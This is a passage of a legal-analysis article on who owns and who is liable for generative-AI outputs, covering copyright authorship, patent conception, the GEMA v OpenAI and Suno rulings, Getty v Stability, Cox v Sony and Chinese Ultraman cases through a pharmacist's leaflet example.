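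The US Copyright Office would probably call much of Li's work re-rolling. But some systems let users fix the "seed", a number that generation starts from, so that repeating a prompt gives nearly the same picture. A user who keeps the seed fixed and changes one setting or phrase at a time can see what each change does. That is closer to adjusting a camera than to re-rolling, although the system still determines how to draw what the user asks for.

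In later cases, Chinese courts have asked claimants to prove how they made the work. In a case reported in 2025, a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect Midjourney pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair because the claimant could not produce records of the creative process. The Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim over an AI-generated picture of a cat pendant for a similar reason, and did not accept the claimant's later re-creation of the process. Allen might therefore lose in China too unless he disclosed his prompts.

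EU governments took a position between these two in a 2024 survey. They agreed that AI-generated content may have copyright only if the human input in the creative process was "significant", and most saw no need for new legislation. The survey didn't settle how much prompting counts as significant. A Czech court held the same year that an AI tool cannot be an author.

### Inventors and conception

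American patent law has its own version of the control test. The inventor is whoever conceived the invention, meaning whoever formed a definite and permanent idea of it in complete, working form, even if other people or machines helped to build and test it. Thaler also tried to have an AI system recognised as an inventor, but in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) a federal appeals court held that only a human can be one.

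In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office replaced its February 2024 guidance on inventions made with AI. Under the earlier guidance, the Office used a test for joint inventors to decide whether a person working with AI had made a significant contribution. The Office now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, so it applies the ordinary test of conception when one person works with AI. It still applies the joint-inventor test when several people work together.

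Suppose the pharmacist asks a model to design a medicine spoon that parents cannot overfill, and the model proposes a particular valve. The pharmacist had a goal but no definite idea of the valve, so a claim to have conceived it would be weak. It would be much stronger if the pharmacist had already worked out the valve and used the model only to calculate its dimensions. If no human conceived the valve, nobody can get a valid American patent on it.

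### The leaflet with one prompt and with heavy editing

Suppose the pharmacist works in the United States and makes the leaflet in two ways. In the first version, the pharmacist types one request and prints the result. In the second, the pharmacist writes a new introduction, rewrites much of the text, supplies a sketch that remains visible in the main picture, and chooses and places a dozen illustrations. The Copyright Office's approach would probably give these results:

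| Part of the leaflet | Owner after a single prompt | Owner after heavy editing |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text left unchanged | Nobody | Nobody |
| Text the pharmacist wrote or creatively rewrote | There is none | Pharmacist |
| Generated pictures | Nobody | Nobody, except for the visible parts of the pharmacist's sketch |
| Selection and arrangement | Nobody, or the app builder if its designers created the layout | Pharmacist, for the pharmacist's own choices |
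| The copied drawing | Whoever already held the copyright | Whoever already held the copyright |

If the pharmacist made the leaflet as part of a job, the pharmacy would own the pharmacist's share.

No other party can claim the parts that the table assigns to nobody. Neither the developer nor the fine-tuner decided what this leaflet would express. The app builder's hidden instructions affect every leaflet, but they are prompts, like the pharmacist's. Joint authorship doesn't solve the problem, because each joint author has to contribute expression that copyright would protect. If the pharmacist and the app builder each contributed only ideas to the generated text, the text still has no author.

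A rival pharmacy could then copy the generated text and pictures, but not the illustrator's drawing. The app builder's contract might forbid its customers to do this, but it would not bind anyone else. In Britain, section 9(3) might still give the pharmacist copyright in the text.

Some respondents to the Copyright Office's consultation wanted such output protected, to encourage people to produce more of it. Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, replied that the hope of owning outputs drives very little innovation in generative AI. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, feared that protected AI output would crowd out human work. The office recommended no change to the law. The case for protecting the leaflet is weak, because it cost little to make and a pharmacy has other reasons to inform its customers.

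The edited version has more protection, but a rival could still copy any generated paragraph that the pharmacist left unchanged. To register this version, the pharmacist would have to disclaim the generated material if there was more than a trivial amount. Correcting the child's dose would be a vital edit, but it would add no protection, because the dose is a fact and copyright does not protect facts.

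## The control test for liability: who governed the harmful output

The US Copyright Office denies copyright to most people who prompt AI systems because the system, not the user, determines what the output looks like. When an output copies someone else's work, AI companies have argued roughly the opposite, that the user made the copy by typing the prompt. The Munich Regional Court I rejected that defence against OpenAI in November 2025 and against the music generator Suno in July 2026, holding both times that the company behind the model controlled the output.

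### *GEMA v OpenAI*: nine song lyrics

GEMA, which manages the rights of songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs, including Kristina Bach's hit "Atemlos" and Rolf Zuckowski's Christmas song "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei". According to LG München I's judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of each song by title, then for its chorus and verses. ChatGPT did not search the web, so the words had to come from the model. Some answers contained mistakes, but the court found all nine lyrics recognisable. ChatGPT reproduced the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad" word for word.

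According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), OpenAI argued that ChatGPT produces text only in response to prompts, so the user was the text's creator and was responsible for it. The court disagreed, saying in a statement quoted by Euronews (2025) that "the defendants, not the users, are responsible for this." OpenAI ran the models, had chosen training data that included the lyrics, and was responsible for the models' architecture and for whatever they had memorised, while the users had supplied little more than a title.

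The court called this control *Tatherrschaft*, a term from German criminal law for command over an act. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that control may pass from the provider to a user who "provoked" the output, but that simple prompts like GEMA's do not transfer it.

GEMA's lawyers also set up custom agents for some of the queries, as an app builder might. The agents' instructions described the chatbot as an expert that knew every artist's lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and completely. The court still held OpenAI responsible, so an app builder's instructions don't necessarily relieve the developer of responsibility, even when they invite the model to recite.

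### *GEMA v Suno*: six compositions

Suno's users enter lyrics or describe a song, choose a style, and receive two recordings. GEMA sued over the music of "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Rasputin", "Daddy Cool", "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". It made no claim about the original recordings. According to the Munich Regional Court I (2026), GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in the original lyrics, the title and a broad style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices". They specified no melody, harmony or rhythm, but Suno still returned songs with recognisably the same tunes.

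They entered each prompt repeatedly without changing it: 4 times for "Mambo No. 5", 8 for "Rasputin", 12 for "Forever Young", 14 for "Daddy Cool", 124 for "Big in Japan" and 176 for "Atemlos". They submitted one of the outputs for each song.

Suno argued that responsibility lay "solely with the claimant as the user", according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). It said that GEMA had spent months provoking the model with detailed prompts, that the number and stress of the syllables had determined the rhythm and melodic contour, and that Suno's terms of service prohibited infringing uses.

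The court gave much the same reasons as in the first case. Suno had selected the songs as training data, trained the models on them and designed the architecture, while GEMA's prompts had not specified the music. Under this ruling, typing a prompt does not by itself make the user the copier, even if the prompt sets off the copying.

Suno also compared its service to an online radio recorder, where German courts treat the customer as the person who makes the copy. The court replied that Suno's model was not a recording device. The comparison fails because a customer who records a broadcast picks something that already exists outside the recorder, whereas Suno's own model supplied the tune.

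The court also found that Suno had infringed by giving the public access to a model that had memorised the songs, because this communicated them to the public whether or not anyone prompted the model to reproduce them. In case a higher court sees Suno's role as only indirect, the judges added that Suno had played a central part and knew the risk. Researchers had shown in 2021 that training data could be extracted from models, and there were YouTube tutorials on making cover versions with Suno.

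Suno also relied on Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which limits the liability of services that store information provided by their users. The court denied Suno this protection because its model had created the recordings, which made them Suno's own information rather than material it passively stored for someone else.

Neither ruling is final. OpenAI's case is before the Munich Higher Regional Court, and the Suno judgment was still open to appeal when Simmons & Simmons wrote on 19 August 2026.

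### What counts as a simple prompt

The Munich Regional Court I called GEMA's prompts simple and open-ended, even though they included entire song lyrics, because it compared them with the music that GEMA said Suno had copied. Lyrics affect where the stresses fall, but the same words can fit a slow ballad or a fast dance song, in any key and to any sequence of notes. A genre label such as "disco" also leaves most of those choices open.

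On this reasoning, a prompt can control one part of an output and still count as simple for another. If GEMA had sued Suno over the words in the recordings, Suno could have argued much more strongly that the user had supplied them. In the OpenAI case, GEMA said the model had copied the words themselves, and the prompts had only asked for them.

The court's example of provoking was a user who changes the input several times, with evaluative or suggestive additions that steer the result. A user who kept telling Suno to move the melody closer to "Forever Young" would fit. But ordinary users often correct outputs too. A pharmacist who asks for a friendlier picture and then a larger teddy bear is steering the result without intending to copy anything. The rule makes more sense if the user has to steer towards the protected work. The court did not say this, and did not need to, because GEMA never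 varied its prompts.

Liability is harder to assign when a user asks for a song by title. A user who types "Give me the lyrics of 'Atemlos'" has chosen the work to be copied, but the court treated such prompts as simple because the model supplied all the words. One could reasonably think that choosing the work matters more than the court allowed, and American courts have often given it more weight.

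The court's idea of control also doesn't require foresight. The court asked whose decisions had put the lyrics in the model. OpenAI called the reproduction of training data a "rare bug", and according to the judgment, researchers have no complete way to prevent it. OpenAI probably couldn't have predicted which lyrics ChatGPT would recite, so if control meant predicting the output, neither the company nor the user would have had it. This test is a defensible basis for liability, though it is closer to responsibility for creating a risk than to control in the everyday sense.

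### Picking one output from hundreds

GEMA entered the same prompts repeatedly and chose the outputs that showed the copying most clearly. Suno saw the repeated attempts as manipulation. The court answered that re-entering an identical prompt in an independent run changes neither the input nor the model's parameters, so the probability of each possible output stays the same. The US Copyright Office relies on the same point when it compares re-entering a prompt to re-rolling dice.

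The answer is right about who caused the copy, but it doesn't show how often copying happens. Suppose 1% of the recordings Suno makes from a certain prompt are close enough to the original to infringe. At two recordings per prompt, 176 prompts produce 352 recordings, and the chance that at least one infringes is 1 − 0.99³⁵², or about 97%. With 4 prompts, the chance is about 8%. A persistent claimant can therefore find a rare copy that most users would never hear.

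GEMA said that its other attempts had also produced infringing songs and that it had submitted the clearest. The court did not need to establish how often Suno produced infringing songs, because a long match in melody and harmony is very unlikely to arise by chance, even in 352 attempts. One such output is therefore good evidence that the model had memorised the song. The court added that Suno had 2.2 million visitors in a single month, so the public had access to the song even if only one prompt in 176 reproduced it.

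This is enough for an order to stop copying. How often the fault occurs matters more when a court works out damages or asks whether a company took reasonable care, because a fault in one output in four is worse than a fault in one in several hundred. The Munich court held Suno liable for damages in principle but has not set an amount. Simmons & Simmons expect future claimants to need repeatable outputs from prompts that are not "over-engineered and suggestive".

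Selecting an output can still make a user responsible for its consequences. A user who generates 352 recordings and publishes the one closest to "Atemlos" decided which recording to release, even though they didn't control how the model made it.

### *Getty Images v Stability AI*

A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London decided the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty had dropped its claim that generated pictures copied its photographs, so the court never decided who would be responsible for such copying.

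The London court did hold Stability liable for trade mark infringement in a small number of instances, because some generated pictures carried versions of the watermarks that Getty and its iStock business put on their photographs. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, model providers cannot shift this liability to users. Someone who wants a picture rarely has a reason to ask for another company's watermark, and the model can draw one only because its training pictures contained it. The London and Munich courts reached similar results on this point.

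Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy", which would make it unlawful to import into the UK. The judge accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but only if it had contained a copy at some point, and held that the model's parameters never had. The training collection was about 220 terabytes and the parameters were 3.44 gigabytes, so the model could not have stored all the pictures.

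Suno similarly argued in Munich that its parameters could not hold even 1% of its training data. The court called this irrelevant, because GEMA needed to show only that the model had memorised six pieces. The court accepted as sufficient that simple prompts could make those pieces audible again.

Taylor Wessing attribute the different results mainly to the evidence. Getty had not shown that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of its works, while GEMA produced recognisable lyrics. This explains much of the difference, but the legal tests may also differ. The London judge asked whether the parameters stored a copy, and the Munich court was satisfied that a user could retrieve the work.

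The answer matters a great deal to the companies between the developer and the user. If a model contains a copy of the illustrator's drawing, a fine-tuner or app builder makes another copy whenever it installs the model on its own servers, even if no leaflet shows the drawing. If the model contains no copy, those companies need to worry only about its output. In the week of 9 November 2026, Getty asked the Court of Appeal to overturn the copyright ruling, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal will not settle who is responsible for copied photographs, because Getty dropped that claim.

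### Volitional conduct in American law

Direct copyright infringement carries strict liability under American law, so a person can infringe without knowing it. But the person must have done something that counts as the copying, which courts call volitional conduct. The requirement goes back to a 1995 case in which a user had posted Church of Scientology texts through the internet provider Netcom. The judge held that Netcom had not directly infringed merely because its system automatically copied what the user posted.

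In 2008 a federal appeals court applied the idea to Cablevision, a cable company that let customers record programmes on its servers. The court held that the customer made the copy by pressing the button, and compared Cablevision to a shop that lets people use its photocopier. Dissenting in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), a case about an online television service, Justice Scalia explained that a video-on-demand service is different because it chooses the films on offer, even though it also responds automatically to its customers.

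Like the photocopier, generative AI runs automatically when a user types a prompt, which favours the developer. But the developer resembles the video service in having chosen the material that the model learned from. A user who asks for the lyrics of a named song looks much like the Cablevision customer, and an American court might hold that user responsible, although the Munich court did not. But a user who asks for a picture of a sleeping child and receives a copy of an illustrator's drawing has not chosen a work to copy.

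The developer could answer that it didn't choose the drawing either. It collected millions of pictures automatically, and no employee decided to put this one in a leaflet. In a 2019 case over photographs on Zillow, a property website, another appeals court looked for something beyond the general operation of a service, such as selecting the material or instigating the copying. If a judge applied that test strictly and also excused the user, there would be no direct infringer for the drawing in the leaflet. The illustrator might then also lose any claim against a company that profited from someone else's infringement, since such claims normally require a direct infringer. The illustrator would still have a separate claim against the developer for copying during training.

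This would be an odd result, and a judge could avoid it by treating the choice of training data as a selection of material. The volition cases were meant to protect companies whose customers decide what to copy, and that rationale is much weaker when a company's model inserts a work that no customer requested.

### *Like Company v Google*: an answer to a user's request

The EU's highest court is considering who is responsible when a chatbot answers from web pages it has just retrieved. The Hungarian press publisher Like Company sued Google after its Gemini chatbot displayed text that partly matched the publisher's website. According to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*, a Budapest court asked the EU court whether a response containing protected content is a reproduction by the AI provider when a user's query prompted it.

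Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, delivered his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* on 3 November 2026. He set aside the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles (Szpunar, 2026). He focused on retrieval and on whether the chatbot's provider carries out the acts of use. According to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, he suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright.

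His opinion does not bind the court, which often but not always follows its Advocates General. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation.

Retrieval changes who has control. In the GEMA cases, the songs were in the model because of its training. With retrieval, the text comes from a search run after the user asks. Google runs both the search and the model, but in the leaflet maker the two belong to different companies. If the app builder's software had fetched the illustrator's drawing from a collection of medical pictures and placed it in the leaflet, the app builder would be the obvious party to hold responsible, whatever the developer's model had memorised.

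### Statements that nobody at the company wrote

German courts have used similar reasoning for false statements. In 2024 a court in Kiel held a business-information portal responsible for wrongly reporting that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. Software had processed the official notices and published the mistake without a human check. The portal could not blame the software because it had chosen to publish automatically.

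A Munich court applied this logic to generative AI in June 2026, when it treated Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates and displays with its search results, as Google's own statements. An ordinary result links to a page that someone else wrote, but an overview is new text and may contain a claim that none of the linked pages makes. The ruling matches the refusal of hosting immunity in Suno's case. A company that generates the content cannot easily describe itself as a neutral carrier of other people's content. American companies raise a comparable defence under Section 230, which protects online services from liability for what others post.

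This reasoning points first to the app builder for the wrong dose in the leaflet, because its product generated the sentence. The pharmacy isn't excused, because the dose becomes its statement too once it prints the leaflet and gives it to parents. Whether either must pay for the child's injury depends on further rules about defects and reasonable care.

### When several companies share the control

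OpenAI and Suno each trained a model and offered it to the public in their own products. The Munich court therefore did not have to decide which of its reasons mattered most. In the leaflet case, those reasons lead to different companies:

| Reason for finding control | Company it fits in the leaflet case |
|---|---|
| Chose training data that contained the work | Developer, or the fine-tuner if the drawing was in its medical collection |
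| Designed the model's architecture | Developer |
| Trained the model so that it memorised the work | Developer, and perhaps the fine-tuner |
| Runs the model that produces the copy | Whichever company hosts it |
| Gives the public access | App builder |

Fine-tuning makes it harder to say who caused the memorisation. Models tend to memorise items that appear many times in the training data, so a drawing that appeared once in the developer's data and fifty times in the fine-tuner's may be in the model mainly because of the fine-tuner. A court could test this by giving the same prompts to the developer's original model. If the original also produces the drawing, the developer's training was probably enough. If only the fine-tuned version does, the fine-tuner is more likely to be the cause, though fine-tuning might merely have made the model more likely to reproduce a drawing it had already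 memorised.

The developer of an open-weight model has no control over the copies of it that other companies run. Under German law, the maker of a copy is whoever technically carries out the copying, which suggests that the company running the model is the maker. In the London case, Getty likewise succeeded over the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion only for pictures made through Stability's own services.

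The developer of an open-weight model would still have chosen the training data. If the Munich court is right that a model can contain a copy, the developer also copied the drawing when it trained and stored the model, and gave a copy to everyone who downloaded it. Publishing the parameters might then reduce the developer's responsibility for individual leaflets but expose it to a broader claim over the model.

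A rule that always blamed the host would be easy to apply, since server records show who ran the model. But the host may be a small app builder that could not check the training data, and the company that chose the data would escape liability. Always blaming the developer would reach the source of the drawing but excuse an app builder that switched off a working filter. Holding both responsible avoids these gaps. The Munich rulings do not prevent this, because they held that the providers controlled the outputs without limiting control to one company.

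### Who controlled the copied drawing?

The pharmacist asked for an illustrated leaflet about a children's medicine without naming a drawing or illustrator or specifying the picture's composition. By the Munich standard, this is a simple prompt, and the pharmacist did not control the making of the copy.

The app builder offered the service and could have filtered the pictures. If it also runs the model, the German rule on who makes a copy applies to it directly. If it instead sends each request to the developer's servers, the developer both trained and ran the model, and has little basis for blaming anyone further along the chain. The fine-tuner trained the model on medical text, not pictures, so it probably did nothing to put the drawing in the model.

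The answer would be different if the pharmacist had uploaded the illustrator's drawing and asked for a close imitation. The pharmacist would then have determined what the picture expressed, and the exception for provoked outputs should apply. A request for a picture "in the style of" the illustrator falls in between, because it steers the model towards one person's work, but copyright doesn't protect style alone, and a user can want the style without wanting a copy of any particular drawing. If the app builder had written that request into its hidden instructions, the app builder would have done the steering without the pharmacist's knowledge.

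Printing the finished leaflet is a separate act, and the pharmacist alone decided to reproduce and sell it. The illustrator could therefore ask a German court to stop the pharmacy from selling the leaflet, even though the pharmacy did not create the copy. Damages, however, require at least negligence. The pharmacist could say that nothing about the picture suggested it was copied, but German courts expect people who use copyrighted works to check carefully that they have permission, and relying on the fact that software made the picture may not be enough.

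## The benefit test: who profits from the output

The Munich court held OpenAI and Suno responsible because they controlled what their models produced. Under the benefit test, by contrast, whoever profits from an activity should also bear the losses it causes. A pharmacy that sells leaflets, and the companies it pays for the software, should not be able to keep their earnings while the illustrator and the injured child bear the losses.

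### Why the party that gains should pay

One justification is fairness. If a business profits from an activity that will occasionally hurt someone, it seems unjust for a stranger to bear the injury while the business keeps the money, even if nobody was careless.

The other justification is that a business should pay the full cost of its activity. Suppose the app builder spends 40 cents to produce a leaflet and sells it for 50 cents, and errors cause an average of 20 cents of harm per leaflet. If the app builder never pays for the harm, it makes 10 cents on a leaflet whose full cost is 60 cents. If it does pay, it has to raise the price, make the leaflets safer or stop selling them.

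A court can rely on one of these justifications while doubting another. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship, which was under repair in a dry dock, opened the dock's valves and damaged the dock. Judge Henry Friendly doubted that making the government pay would lead to a better use of resources. He held the government liable anyway, because a business can't justly disclaim responsibility for accidents that are characteristic of its activities.

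The full-cost argument also has a gap. A company is rarely paid for all the good its product does. For example, parents who read an accurate leaflet benefit without paying the app builder. If the app builder has to pay for all the harm but is paid for only part of the good, it might withdraw a product that does more good than harm.

### Employers, employees and contractors

The most familiar use of the benefit test is an employer's vicarious liability. An employer must pay for wrongs that its employees commit within the scope of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. If a pharmacist carelessly prints the wrong dose for a child, the pharmacy that employs the pharmacist is liable to the child. It would not be liable if the pharmacist injured someone while driving on holiday.

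Employers generally aren't liable for the wrongs of independent contractors, even though a pharmacy gains just as much from a leaflet by a freelance writer as from one by an employee. The law treats them differently because an employer has the right to direct how an employee does the work, so even an employer's liability depends on control as well as benefit.

### Landlords and dance halls

American courts extended employers' liability to copyright. In *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit wrote that a defendant is vicariously liable for someone else's infringement, even without knowing about it, if the defendant profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer.

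Courts often compare a landlord with the owner of a dance hall. A landlord does not supervise the tenant and collects the same rent whether or not the tenant infringes copyright at home. A dance hall's owner controls the premises and profits when a band that plays songs without permission brings in paying customers. In 1963, a court held a department store liable for bootleg records that another business sold inside it, because the store could supervise the business and took a percentage of every sale.

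A defendant can benefit financially from infringement without earning a commission on it. In a 1996 case, the operator of a swap meet earned nothing from sales of counterfeit recordings, but charged for admission and parking. The court held that this could be enough, because the recordings were a "draw" for customers. Napster, a music-sharing service, had a direct interest in its users' copying because pirated music attracted more users, on whom its future revenue depended. America Online was not vicariously liable for infringing material on a forum, because there was no evidence that anyone had joined or stayed for that material.

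### Who profited from Cox's customers?

Cox Communications sold internet access to 6 million homes and businesses. Some customers shared music illegally in 2013 and 2014, and Sony and other music companies sued Cox instead of the customers. The companies' agent had sent Cox 163,148 notices of infringement. Over that period Cox cut off 32 customers for breaking its rules and more than 600,000 for not paying their bills. In one internal message, someone at Cox suggested giving a repeat offender another chance and mentioned that he paid $317.63 a month.

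A jury found Cox liable and awarded $1 billion, or $99,830.29 for each of 10,017 works. These were statutory damages, which a jury can set without proof of the owners' losses or the defendant's profits. It is hard to defend such an award as making Cox pay the full cost of its business, since nobody had to measure that cost.

The Fourth Circuit reversed the finding of vicarious liability because customers paid the same flat fee whatever they did online. Cox would have earned just as much if they had all stopped infringing. Sony pointed out that file-sharing made up about 13% of Cox's traffic and that over 99% of it was infringing. It added that customers with 20 or more notices paid more on average than those with one or two. The court found no evidence that anyone had chosen Cox, or paid for a faster connection, in order to infringe. People also buy fast connections for lawful films and games,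 or because they have large households.

Sony asked the Supreme Court whether a defendant must expect gain from the infringement itself or only from the business in which it occurs. The Court declined to hear that question in June 2025 (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). A congressional committee's report on the 1976 Copyright Act gives Sony some support, because it describes vicarious infringers as expecting "either direct or indirect benefit" from an infringing performance.

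The fairness argument arguably favours Sony's broader version, since a business profits from the activity as a whole. But nearly every supplier to an infringer, including the electricity company, profits in that sense. If courts adopted the broader version, they would have to rely almost entirely on the supervision requirement to exclude such suppliers.

### What the Supreme Court decided in *Cox v. Sony*

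The Supreme Court did agree to hear Cox's appeal on contributory infringement, which is liability for encouraging or helping someone else to infringe. Lower courts had generally required that the defendant know of the infringement and materially contribute to it. The Fourth Circuit had upheld the contributory infringement verdict against Cox because Cox kept serving customers it knew were likely to infringe again.

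On March 25, 2026, the Court reversed that ruling. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), it held that to be liable, a provider must intend its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement, for example by advertising its service for that purpose, or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it is not enough.

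All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, would have still allowed claims for aiding and abetting, as other areas of law do. She thought such a claim would fail here too, because Cox knew which connection someone had used to infringe but not who in the household had done so.

Ochoa criticises the majority in *Cox* for treating products and services alike. A company that sells a video recorder has no further contact with the buyer, but an internet provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and can learn what particular ones are doing. A developer that publishes its model's parameters is like the seller, while one that hosts its model is like the internet provider and can see a user repeatedly request the same copyrighted character. Under *Cox*, even the hosting developer would not be contributorily liable merely for continuing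 to serve that user.

### Claims against AI companies after *Cox*

Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) concludes that a general-purpose AI provider should not be contributorily liable just because it knows that some users infringe. The *Cox* ruling has already affected news publishers' litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft. The publishers withdrew their claim that the companies had materially contributed to users' infringement. A judge then refused to let them add a new contributory claim against Microsoft, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

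Copyright owners have a better chance of winning if an AI company advertised the copying. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued the Chinese company MiniMax over its video generator, Hailuo. The law firm Offit Kurman reports that the studios accuse MiniMax of promoting Hailuo with clips of their characters and of sponsoring tutorials on making videos such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park". In May 2026, a federal judge let both the direct and secondary infringement claims go forward, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026). The studios still have to prove their allegations.

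Midjourney is relying on *Cox* against Disney and Warner Bros. In August 2026 it argued that the studios had not shown that it gave "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement to infringe, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026).

A claim can also target one part of a general product. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes a suit in which authors allege that NVIDIA's toolkit for building language models included scripts for downloading and preparing a dataset that contained pirated books. NVIDIA answered that the toolkit had many lawful uses, but the judge looked at the scripts separately and found it plausible that they had no lawful uses. An app builder could face a similar claim over a button for redrawing a famous character, even if the rest of its product were harmless.

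Another judge allowed a photographer's claims against Twitter to continue because the company had allegedly ignored more than 100 notices about specific pictures. The judge said Cox's case was different because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's statement that knowledge and inaction are not enough for liability, and a higher court may not accept it.

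*Cox* does not protect a company that makes the copy itself, so it now matters more whether the developer or the user is the direct infringer. The decision also leaves vicarious liability formally unchanged, and Ochoa expects copyright owners to rely on it more, since most courts treat the power to cut off a user as sufficient supervision. A developer that hosts its model has that power.

The financial requirement is harder to apply to AI. In October 2025, Judge Eumi Lee let Concord and other music publishers proceed with a vicarious liability claim against Anthropic. The publishers alleged that Anthropic received money each time a user requested their lyrics and each time its API produced them (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Lee rejects Anthropic’s motion to dismiss parts of Concord Music’s complaint*, 2025). Lee also found it plausible that the lyrics attracted customers.

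Payment per request looks more like the department store's percentage than Cox's flat fee. But Anthropic would charge for a recipe too, and a user who couldn't get lyrics might ask for something else. A user on a monthly subscription would pay nothing extra for the lyrics. It matters more whether people use the service because it supplies the lyrics. The publishers filed a second suit against Anthropic in January 2026 but did not pursue vicarious liability in it. They dropped the claim after *Cox*, according to the blog AI Musicpreneur, though they may bring it again.

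This doctrine suits cases where the copied material attracts customers. No pharmacist knew the copied drawing was in the leaflet, so it attracted nobody to the leaflet maker. Even if the app builder could have closed the pharmacist's account, its subscription fee probably isn't a direct profit from the infringement. If the app builder took a percentage of every leaflet sold and could stop the sales, its position would be much closer to the department store's.

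### The Ultraman rulings

Chinese courts have treated profit differently in cases about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The Chinese company that holds exclusive rights to the character sued two AI services over pictures of it.

The Guangzhou Internet Court decided the first case in February 2024, according to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement*. The defendant charged members for generating pictures but used another company's model, so it was an app builder. The claimant entered prompts and received pictures of Ultraman. The court held that the service had infringed the rights to copy and adapt the character.

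The Guangzhou court criticised the service for having no complaints procedure, giving users no warning about infringement and failing to label its pictures as AI-generated. It ordered the service to prevent further infringing pictures and to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. The service had already started blocking some prompts, which showed that it had some power to prevent copying. But the court refused to make it remove Ultraman from the training data, because the service had not trained the model. The service's failure to take precautions mattered more to the result than its fees did.

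The service in the Hangzhou case let users do the fine-tuning. They uploaded pictures of Ultraman, chose a base model and trained a LoRA, a small add-on that changes what the base model produces. Other users could then make their own pictures with the add-on. The service displayed AI-generated pictures on its homepage and in sections called "Recommendations" and "IP Works", according to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* (2025).

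The Hangzhou Internet Court found contributory infringement in September 2024 and awarded 30,000 yuan, a tenth of what the claimant had sought. An appeal court agreed that December. It held that the service should have known what its users were doing and had failed to take effective steps to prevent it, according to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). In deciding how much care to expect from the service, the courts considered how it made money, as well as how famous the character was and how obvious the infringement was.

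This follows a rule that China's Supreme People's Court adopted in 2012. An online service owes a higher duty of care if it profits directly from the works its users provide, for example by selling advertisements alongside a particular film. General advertising income and service fees don't count. The rule resembles the American distinction between a draw and a flat fee, but in China direct profit increases the care a service must take, whereas under American vicarious liability a service can be liable even if it took care.

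A Shanghai court cleared a platform in November 2025 in a case about Medusa, a character from a Chinese fantasy series. Chambers reports that the court held the user liable for direct infringement. The platform had a complaints procedure and terms protecting intellectual property, and there was no evidence that it was at fault. So profit alone didn't make a platform liable, and modest precautions could protect it. The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere in China, so a service with the same precautions might still lose there.

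### Should a business answer for AI as it does for an employee?

The security researcher Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders argue in *AI and Liability* (2026) that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of the person or organisation that deploys it. If a company would be liable for mistakes in summaries by human writers, it should be liable for the same mistakes in AI summaries. Otherwise it could replace its writers, lawyers or doctors with cheaper software and escape liability as well.

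Schneier applies this to Google's AI Overviews, which a German court treated as Google's own statements. Tests found mistakes in about 10% of them, and Schneier calculates that 5 trillion searches a year would produce 16,000 wrong summaries every second. The calculation assumes that every search produces a summary, so the real number must be lower. Schneier accepts that liability could be devastating for the feature, and would welcome Google having to make such errors extremely rare.

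The essay also relies on *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot wrongly said that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada refused to pay it and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

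*Moffatt* supports Schneier's result more than his comparison with employees. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website and found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care that its information was accurate. It didn't hold the airline vicariously liable for a careless chatbot, which would have been difficult because vicarious liability normally requires an employee to have committed a wrong, and software owes no legal duties. A court could ask whether a human who gave the same answer would have been careless, but it would still have to decide what knowledge and skill to expect of that human.

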